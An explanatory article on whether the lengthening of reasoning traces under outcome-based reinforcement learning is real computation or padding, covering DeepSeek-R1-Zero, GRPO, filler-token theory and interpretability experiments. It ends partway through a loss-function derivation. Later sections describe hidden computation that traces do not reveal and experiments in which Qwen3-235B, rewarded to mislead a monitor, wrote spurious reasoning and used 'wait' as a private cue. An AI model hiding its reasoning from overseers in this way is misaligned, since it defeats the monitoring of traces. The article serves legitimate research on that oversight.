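# Is the growing length of AI reasoning under reinforcement learning real computation or padding?

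## Reasoning traces, outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Models learn much of this behavior through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In many training runs the traces grow longer, sometimes by thousands of words, while the answers improve. Researchers disagree about whether the extra text causes the improvement. Some of it may carry out steps the model could not otherwise manage, but some may be padding, which takes time and money and can mislead anyone who reads the trace to find out how the model reached its answer.

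### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. To produce a token, it runs the question and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer transforms the activations, which are the numbers the layer below computed at every token position, and passes the result upward. The stack outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this formally, defining the state at each step as the question followed by the output so far, with each step appending one token.

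The stack has the same number of layers however hard the question is. The usual way to work out 47 × 36 is to calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282 and then add the two. A model that must answer at once has to do all of this in one pass through the stack, and it can't add the products until lower layers have computed them. A large model may well manage that for two-digit numbers, or may have memorised the result. Six-digit numbers require a longer chain of dependent steps in the same number of layers.

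Writing out intermediate results lets a model work around its fixed number of layers. Suppose it writes "47 × 30 = 1410". The number comes out at the top of the stack, and once it is part of the text, it goes back in at the bottom, where every layer can use it. An unwritten result can't go back in this way. Later positions can draw on activations at earlier positions, but each layer sees only what lower layers computed there, so a result from a high layer never reaches the layers below it. Theorists have proved formal limits on what a fixed stack can compute with and without extra tokens. The ability to reuse written results is the basic reason to expect that a longer trace could do real computation, though it does not show that any particular trace does.

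### Rewarding only the answer

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the correctness of the final answer, whatever the trace contains. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a base model, one that had only learned to continue text, and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions. A short template told the model to reason first and answer afterwards. Training then repeated a loop:

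1. The current model writes 16 responses to the same question.
2. A program checks each final answer. In mathematics it compares the answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for programming problems it runs the code against test cases.
3. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each score with the rest of the group to get an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the response's own score.
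4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms in the formula limit how far an update can move the model.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including both the step that solved the problem and any unproductive hesitation beside it, because the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

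Nothing in the training loop scores the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did add a second reward, with equal weight, for format, but it only checked that the reasoning sat between the right pair of tags. DeepSeek left the reasoning unscored deliberately, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover. They had also tried scoring intermediate steps, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model could exploit a learned judge. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. That reward puts some pressure on the text, but none on whether the steps are sound or the model uses them.

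### The two curves

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several responses raised it to 86.7%. The first version of the paper gave the single-response figure as 71.0%, which commentaries such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeat. Response length also rose steadily during training. DeepSeek plots this increase and says the model came to generate "hundreds to thousands of tokens" as it works on a problem.

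DeepSeek's researchers think the second curve explains the first. They call length "thinking time" and write that its growth encouraged the model to reflect and explore alternative solutions, which raised performance. As evidence, they counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace, the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote of an "aha moment", and started again. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a tutorial from November 2026, still presents the episode as the model learning to allocate more thinking time.

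This is where the question began. OpenAI's o1 had come out a few months earlier, but DeepSeek published the curves and released the model weights, so other people could check the interpretation. That interpretation has some weaknesses. The accuracy curve comes from AIME problems and the length curve from the training questions, so they do not describe the same responses. DeepSeek also writes that intrinsic adaptation alone drove the growth in length, yet the same paper reports a jump in both curves at step 8,200, when the team raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Accuracy might have jumped because the extra tokens contributed useful computation. It might also have jumped because some responses had been hitting the limit before they stated an answer, and so scored zero regardless of their reasoning.

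DeepSeek's own earlier attempts also show that a similar rise in length can come with quite different text. Before the large run, the team tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). These models' responses grew longer too, but they became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve.

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 mathematics questions. They found that it already used reflective language, such as "Aha", "wait" and offers to verify the problem, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. So reinforcement learning amplified a way of talking that the base model already had, and a count of "wait" is poor evidence of what that language does. Liu and colleagues also argued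 that part of the growth in length may come from the way GRPO's loss function treats long wrong answers.

Reviewers for the journal Nature raised a related worry about the paper. DeepSeek toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The published version still used the term "thinking time". Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reported that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the reviewers, thought it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model.

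### Written computation, hidden computation and padding

"Real or padding" sounds like a choice between two things, but there are three possibilities. In written computation, the trace states an intermediate result and later tokens use it, as with the 1,410 above. In hidden computation, the model does useful work in its activations at positions where the text does not state that work. Padding is text that contributes neither. A single response can contain all three. Here is an invented one:

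> I need 47 × 36. Split the 36: 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282. Okay, now let me put these together carefully. Hmm, wait, let me make sure I read the question properly. Yes, it asks for the product. 1410 + 282 = 1692.

The two partial products are written computation if the model reads them back from the text when it adds them. The sentence "Okay, now let me put these together carefully" doesn't mention carries, but it is hidden computation if the model's activations are already working them out during those words and the final sum would be wrong more often without those positions. The sentences about reading the question properly are padding if removing them would not affect the sum.

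The labels depend on these suppositions, not on the words. We could swap the suppositions about the two vague passages without changing the text of either. Even "47 × 30 = 1410" may not be written computation, since a model that could get from the question to 1,692 in one pass might write the partial products and never use them. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the text or examine the activations.

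Reinforcement learning can easily produce pure padding. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a small image-and-text model that was rewarded directly for longer responses. Its responses became much longer, but its accuracy barely changed. Ordinary outcome-based training can also produce padding when it is unstable. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that accuracy and length usually rose together across a range of open models, but Mistral-7B often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Padding is harder to identify when the traces read sensibly and the model is improving.

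Hidden computation is hard to classify as either real computation or padding. It helps the model reach correct answers, so cutting it would lead to more mistakes. But someone who reads the trace to supervise the model learns almost as little from it as from padding. It may even be worse than padding for supervision, because the model is doing work that the words don't reveal.

### Three questions about a trace

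Arguments about whether reasoning is "real" often run together three questions with different answers:

- Did the text affect this particular answer?
- Does the habit of writing such text raise accuracy on average?
- Does the text tell a reader why the model answered as it did?

A trace can make an answer worse. If the model in the example had written 47 × 6 = 292 and carried the slip forward, it would have answered 1,702, and the mistake would have come entirely from the trace. Long traces can also help on average without helping in every case. A model may need them for competition problems and still write a long trace for a sum it could do without one. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions, and that even 1 + 1 can take it tens of tokens.

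Whether a trace explains an answer and whether it influences that answer are separate questions. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that a model could write a detailed, easily checked derivation that had no causal link to its answer, or depend heavily on a trace too vague or incomplete for anyone else to follow. They therefore measured accuracy, causal importance and sufficiency separately. To measure causal importance, they cut the trace at successive points and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer shifted. To measure sufficiency, they tested whether a second model, given only the trace with the stated answer removed, reached the same answer as it did when it could also see the question. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy without reliably raising causal importance or sufficiency.

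Even if a reader can recover the answer from a trace, the trace may not explain how the model reached it, because the model may never have used that derivation, even if it is sound. The tone of a trace is no better a guide to how the model reached its answer. Before the reinforcement learning that produced R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on traces that annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person, because users found this more engaging. DeepSeek cautions that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much.

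### Which models the evidence comes from

Most tests of these questions need the full trace, and many also require editing the trace or reading the model's activations. To cut a trace short or alter a step, an experimenter has to put edited text in place of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there. To read activations, the experimenter has to run the model on hardware that exposes them. Both are straightforward with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Liu and colleagues were able to examine the base model R1-Zero was trained from because they could host it themselves. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a Llama model of 3 billion. Much of the evidence comes from models like these and from DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives, many of them far smaller than the systems most people use.

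The traces of closed models are also ordinary text, which the model writes to a scratchpad before its answer. The 2026 blog post *What Is Reasoning* explains this using the visible format of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The companies keep the scratchpad private. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, as it stood in late November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no thinking text by default. Customers also can't turn thinking off on those two models, so they can't compare answers with and without it.

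OpenAI has a similar policy for its models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not expose the raw reasoning tokens and provides summaries only on request, but it reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google also offers summaries of Gemini 3.5's "raw thoughts", according to its guide *Gemini thinking*. These experiments need the trace itself, because a summary may omit the repetition and hesitation whose function is in doubt, and editing a summary does not change the reasoning behind it. An outsider can therefore measure how long GPT-6.2 Astra reasons but cannot test which of those tokens matter. For the leading closed models, that evidence has to come from the developers or people they give access to.

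## What extra tokens can compute, with and without meaningful text

A reasoning trace can help a model in two ways. It records intermediate results that later tokens can use, and it gives the model more positions at which to run its layers before it has to answer. To measure the effect of the extra positions alone, researchers have replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, such as dots or counting sequences, that don't record intermediate results. Theory predicts that filler tokens help with some kinds of problem but not others. Since late 2025, experiments on large models have found gains from filler tokens, though usually much smaller than those from reasoning.

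### Parallel room and serial steps

If a model with 60 layers must answer a question immediately, its longest chain of dependent steps is limited by those 60 layers. Putting 100 dots between the question and the answer makes the model do far more computation in total, because it runs all 60 layers at every dot. Each dot's layers can also draw on the question and on earlier dots. But the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same length, because a dot can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as written text does. The next token is another dot regardless of what the layers have computed.

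Some tasks need only extra tokens, whose text need not be meaningful. In a task called 3SUM, the model reads a list of items and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero. Each digit column is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three items qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10, which leaves 00. Each triple can be checked independently, so a hundred token positions could check a hundred triples at the same time.

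Other tasks need a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. For example, someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups many times. The model reads the list of shuffles and has to work out where the ball ends up, but the effect of each shuffle depends on where the previous one left the ball. With extra positions, the model can shorten the chain by merging neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on. However, the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed. A model that can write text can instead note the ball's position after each shuffle, and each note needs very little depth.

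### The circuit class TC0

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built in layers and use a mechanism called attention to let each position draw on earlier ones. Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in levels. Each gate turns several ones and zeros into a single one or zero. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

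A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains why filler tokens don't change this. For an input of *n* tokens, a circuit of fixed depth can imitate the transformer using a number of gates bounded by a power of *n*. Adding *n*² dots lengthens the input to *n* + *n*² tokens, so the circuit needs more gates, but their number is still bounded by a power of *n* and the depth stays the same.

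Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that filler lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0, which had been an open question. (Theorists often call filler "padding", even when it does useful computation.) In the proof, each filler position checks one combination of values. A statement about three items, as in 3SUM, has *n*³ combinations, so a list of 12 items needs 1,728 positions, all working in parallel. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also arrives at TC0, and likewise concludes that filler widens the parallel computation but does not let the model solve problems that need more serial steps.

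Tracking a ball through a long series of shuffles is probably outside TC0, and so is deciding whether a path connects two points in a large network. Both claims rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory. A transformer can solve both kinds of problem if it writes a long enough chain of thought.

These theorems concern inputs that grow indefinitely and a slightly idealised form of attention. They establish what some setting of the weights could do, not what training will find. A real model has dozens of layers, so a chain of five or ten steps may fit inside one forward pass. Filler can then help even with a fairly serial problem, by giving the model more room for the parts that can run in parallel.

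In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind showed how to calculate the limit for a particular model. They measure it as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as written text. They calculated upper bounds for the company's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does the same for other networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a related measure that, by construction, does not change under ordinary post-training such as reinforcement learning.

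Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights but adds no layers, so if it teaches a standard transformer to carry out chains of steps too long for one pass, those chains have to run through the tokens the model writes. The tokens need not be readable, but they can't be a fixed string of dots. A looped transformer could avoid this restriction because it runs a block of layers several times before producing a token. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes how this adds serial depth, whereas filler tokens add only workspace.

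### Small transformers that learned to use dots

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn to use filler tokens. They trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples of 3SUM. On lists of 12 items, models that had a row of dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy, while models that had to answer immediately reached 66%, close to chance, even after five times as much training. Both kinds of model learned the task on lists of six items, so the dots became necessary only when the problem was too large for four layers to solve directly.

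To check that the dots held relevant computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer, with access to some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available and reached 98% with 60% of them. That is close to the half an efficient method would need, since the model had about as many dots as there are ordered pairs of items and has to add each pair only once.

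On their other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but the items are scrambled. The code for unscrambling them comes at the end of the input, so the model can't start until it has read the whole list. Accuracy was 78.7% with an immediate answer and 93.6% with filler, nearly as high as the 95.1% with written working.

The models needed special supervision to learn to compute with dots. Half of the 3SUM training examples replaced the dots with written working that listed the sum of each pair in a fixed order. No entry depended on an earlier one, so a model could learn the calculation from the written version and carry it out across the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than models without filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried written working closer to ordinary reasoning, in which later steps depended on the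 results of earlier ones. Models trained on it failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

Most human reasoning has that dependent form, so Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They cited two tests from 2023 on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. They also warned against assuming that larger models would fail to benefit too.

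### Filler in large models

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models do benefit from filler tokens. His experiments prevent a model from reasoning in words. The prompt asks for only a number and includes ten solved examples to show the format. A count follows the problem, "1 2 3" and so on up to a chosen number, and then the model has to answer. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the response with "Answer:", so that the model could only complete it.

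On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right without filler and 51.0% with a count to 300. On generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, a count to 100 raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. The choice of filler hardly mattered on the competition problems, where dots gave 50% and "lorem ipsum" placeholder text gave 51%. Stating the problem five times instead of once gave 51.2%.

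A reader of the post asked whether the wording of the prompt might explain the gain, since it told the model that the filler was there to give it extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt ran Opus 4.5 again on the competition problems with four versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with the original explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
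| The original explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The promise of extra space did almost nothing without the tokens, and the tokens worked just as well under an unhelpful description.

Counting made no significant difference on either dataset for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen3-235B, and it made some other models worse. On arithmetic, GPT-4.1 fell from 15.8% to 11.0% with a count to 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro dropped the most, from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic with a count to 100. The string of numbers probably interfered with the arithmetic problem next to it. Lack of capacity can't explain the drop, because repeating the problem ten times raised the same model to 68.3%, and counting helped it on the competition problems.

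### An eighth of the gain from reasoning

Greenblatt also ran Opus 4.5 on the competition problems with ordinary reasoning, mainly to check the answer key. With 12,000 reasoning tokens it solved 90.6%. This allows a direct comparison on one model and one set of problems:

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain over an immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45.2% | – |
| Count to 300 | 51.0% | 5.8 points |
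| Count to 1,000 | 51.5% | 6.3 points |
| Count to 3,000 | 50.2% | 5.0 points |
| 12,000 reasoning tokens | 90.6% | 45.4 points |

Counting to 300 recovers 5.8 of the 45.4 points, about an eighth. Counting to 3,000 recovers no more, so the shortfall isn't due only to having fewer tokens.

For this model and these problems, extra positions alone can't explain most of what reasoning does. Reasoning differs from counting in more than the meaning of its text, so meaning may not explain all of the rest. The model chooses its reasoning tokens, so each one can carry a result back into the model's layers, whether or not a human reader would interpret it correctly. The model also had extensive training in reasoning and presumably none in using a count. Experiments that train models on corrupted traces better separate the effect of meaning from the other benefits of writing.

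The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 12,000 tokens contributed to the 90.6% result. A few hundred tokens of written computation scattered through thousands of tokens of padding could produce the same result.

### Does the work happen at the filler positions?

Besides giving a model more room to compute, extra tokens move the answer further from the question and change how attention spreads over the text, and either change might affect accuracy. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) investigated this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using 13 models and 17 kinds of filler. On arithmetic problems of the same type as Greenblatt's, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, almost the same gain Greenblatt found. On four-digit multiplication, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8%.

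A transformer attends only backwards, so it can't work on a question at filler positions that come before it. When Baherwani and colleagues put the word "pause", repeated many times, after a multiplication problem, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points. When they put it before the problem, the gain was 1.6 points. On arithmetic, moving the filler before the problem turned a gain of 6.7 points into a loss of 1.6. We'd expect this if the model works on the question at the filler positions.

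Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. When they tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without solved examples, adding a count as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Without access to the question, those positions could not have computed anything about it, so at least some gains come from something else, perhaps a shift in attention or position.

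Filler can also lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler and close to zero after a list of animals, because it abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. Gains can be misleading too. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but about 90% of its responses contained written reasoning despite the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, and the few that remained probably came from easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by supplying the start of the answer, but the interface for Opus 4.6 does not allow this.

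Accuracy scores therefore can't establish on their own that a model computes anything at the filler positions. That takes a look at the activations.

### Reading intermediate results from the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, provide the most detailed evidence of this kind. They studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four families of task that require the model to find an intermediate result without writing it down. The prompts contained five solved examples, and the models had to answer immediately after the filler.

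| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; find 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

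In the last example, the model has to get from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and 164, with other variables in the prompt as distractions. Kimi K2 had a slightly easier version of this task. Dots, counting and the alphabet in order all gave similar gains. On the one-fact task, scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse. Filler before the question didn't help on any task.

Brauer and colleagues first measured where the model's attention goes when it is about to answer. With or without filler, most of it goes to the instructions and solved examples. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the answer position goes to the question, with the peak at layer 40. With filler, the question's share at that layer drops to 3–4%, and 13–18% goes to the filler. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another, so the dots relay information from the question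 to the answer.

To find out what the relay carries, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which sends the activations at a middle layer straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting ranking of tokens gives a rough reading of what the activations represent at that point. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, one of them appeared at the first few dots and the other at later dots, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, usually both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

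On the systems of equations, the team compared filler with ordinary written reasoning. In written reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. This matches the theoretical account of filler as a wider single pass rather than a longer chain. The comparison was visual and covered only one task, so it doesn't prove that the two processes differ in kind.

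A value may be present in the activations without affecting the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues intervened on the key-value cache, which stores information from each position for later positions to attend to. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the cache at the dots from one run into the other, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer to the question the cache came from rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of pairs, the model gave that answer.

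The transplants also worked for values that the model had calculated rather than recalled. On the systems of equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of pairs but gave the other question's answer in only 6%. In most pairs where the answer changed, the transplant disrupted the calculation without substituting the other question's result.

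A more precise version of the experiment used sums of two atomic numbers, with 53 filler positions. Under the logit lens, 12 of these positions often appeared to hold one of the two numbers. Copying only those 12 produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had very little effect. So the answer depends mainly on the positions that appear to hold the numbers. This is much stronger evidence of hidden computation than a gain in accuracy, and a general shift in attention could not easily produce this result.

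### Decoding without knowing the answer

In the logit-lens experiments, the researchers knew which value to look for. Someone auditing a model usually would not, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that uses only the activations. They apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model. From each token's score they subtract its average score across all questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the problem. They then add up the scores over positions and layers and keep the top 50 tokens. Another language model, the judge, guesses from this list what the first model was working on, without seeing the question or the answer.

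With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the correct intermediate values were among the top two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. Without a judge, the values were the top two candidates on the list in 35–85% of cases.

A capable judge might infer the values instead of reading them from the list, so the team ran controls. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to around 1%. For the sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, replacing the two correct numbers in the list with random ones lowered accuracy from 82% to 39%. Removing everything except numbers lowered it to 36%, about the same as with no judge. The judge seems to use words such as the names of elements to pick the right numbers out of the list, and to mostly fail if those numbers are missing. On the systems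 of equations, which offer no such clues, the judge did not improve on the 82% accuracy from the list alone.

The method depends on intermediate results that correspond to a word or number, so it might miss a plan, a probability or anything else that the logit lens can't turn into recognisable tokens. The tasks also gave the models no reason to conceal their work. Most of the analysis used compressed versions of the models, though the main results for DeepSeek V3 held up in a less compressed version.

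### Filler the model writes itself

Unlike DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 went through reinforcement learning for long reasoning. Brauer and colleagues tested it with its reasoning block left empty. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. In 81% of the sums it got right, both atomic numbers were the top two candidates, without a judge, and they were arranged across the filler much as in Kimi K2. Reinforcement learning apparently had not removed the ability to use filler or changed its form.

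The experimenters supplied the filler in these tests, but a model writes its own reasoning trace. The team therefore had Kimi K2.5 write the filler, with solved examples to copy and an instruction not to reason in words. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts on the systems of equations. Within that group, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after a count to 25. Excluding the attempts that broke the format could distort the comparison somewhat, but the gain is close to the one from supplied filler. Evidently, a model can write one thing while computing another, at least when it has examples to copy.

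### Two different results for DeepSeek V3

Brauer and colleagues nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations, whereas Greenblatt had found almost no benefit for the same model. In Greenblatt's tests, its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 18.0% on generated arithmetic, a difference well within chance, and from 28.2% to 30.4% on competition problems, which is only just statistically significant.

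The tasks probably account for much of the difference. For the one-fact task, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts the model could already recall, and their equations involve a short chain of small calculations. Greenblatt's expressions have five to seven nested operations, including division and remainders, and the model got five out of six wrong without filler. Extra tokens won't help much if a problem needs more steps than the model can fit into one pass. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar split in the later DeepSeek V3.2, which gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic. They also report that Qwen3.5-397B, which could barely do nested arithmetic without filler, did no better with it.

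This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither team ran the other's problems and their prompts differed. Even within Brauer and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on one and 3 on another. A model's result on one set of problems therefore doesn't show whether it can compute over filler on others.

### From filler to real traces

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen hidden computation in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, which rewards anything that leads to correct answers. They rewarded the model for correct answers that followed filler it had written itself, and it soon settled on a few kinds of filler, such as lists of colours and fruits for multiplication. The filler gave hardly any advantage. On multiplication, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was only 1.07 points higher than without filler, and no benefit persisted when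 they tested the trained model.

They then tried to get the model to hide useful work inside ordinary-looking reasoning. They gave it two questions, A and B, and rewarded it for answering B correctly and for keeping the share of its reasoning about B small. The model reduced that share by writing more and more about A, rather than by working on B silently while writing about A. The extra length was padding, because deleting the text about A left the answers to B just as accurate, while deleting the text about B made them worse.

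A separate experiment rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers with traces that would mislead another model. The model learned to state the right answer, write "wait" or "however", and continue with spurious reasoning towards a wrong answer. Although the cue word reads as a change of mind, the model used it as a private signal to return to its first answer. These results come from one model under unusual rewards, so they can't rule out that longer or different training would produce more hidden computation.

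Nearly all the positive evidence for hidden computation comes from models that were kept from reasoning in words. The prompts forbade it, and the experimenters left the reasoning block empty or supplied the first word of the answer. A model that can write "102" and then "81" has less need to hold those values silently across a row of dots. Brauer and colleagues do not settle whether reinforcement learning changes what a model computes silently when it can also reason aloud. Their experiments show that current models can do useful computation that the accompanying text does not describe, but not that the long traces from reinforcement learning rely on it.

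## Why reinforcement learning makes traces longer

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can lengthen traces in two ways, which *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Longer attempts may earn more reward, so training selects for them. The loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model's weights, may also treat long and short responses differently even when length has no effect on correctness. Either cause can produce a rising length curve like R1-Zero's, but only the first gives any reason to think the extra tokens help.

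### When longer attempts earn more reward

Suppose a model answers a hard question in two styles. Half its attempts take about 500 tokens and succeed 10% of the time, and the other half take about 5,000 tokens and succeed 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives the short attempts an average advantage of −0.25 and the long ones +0.25, and each update makes the long style more likely. If both styles succeeded equally often, both average advantages would be zero and the reward would favour neither.

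Long attempts may succeed for reasons other than their extra tokens. For example, short attempts may often fail to state an answer in the required format. GRPO can also reinforce text that accompanied success without contributing to it. Such text is sometimes called vestigial reasoning.

Averages over many questions don't show which length GRPO reinforces, because GRPO compares a response only with others to the same question. The common finding that wrong answers are longer than right ones therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with this account. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. On 500 mathematics problems, the model's correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. Hard questions can contribute to this gap because they lead to both longer responses and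 more mistakes.

Training can only select from what the model already writes. DeepSeek-V3-Base writes self-corrections, and so do other base models. Liu and colleagues found them in nearly all the base models they examined, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. They searched responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and had GPT-4o-mini check for false matches and for reflection that used none of the phrases. Training can therefore lengthen traces just by making such passages more frequent.

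Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they included reflection. For each question that had prompted reflection, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without it. Responses with reflection were no more accurate on nearly half the questions. On the rest they were more accurate, so the reward would favour reflection there whether or not it caused the improvement.

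### GRPO divides by response length

Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth comes from GRPO's objective, the quantity that training tries to increase:

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*Lᵢ*) Σₜ min(*ρᵢₜAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢₜ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *Aᵢ*)

*G* is the number of responses to the question, *Lᵢ* is the length of response *i* in tokens, and *Aᵢ* is its advantage. The ratio *ρᵢₜ* is the current probability of token *t* divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It starts at 1, and the clip removes the incentive to move it far outside a narrow range around 1.

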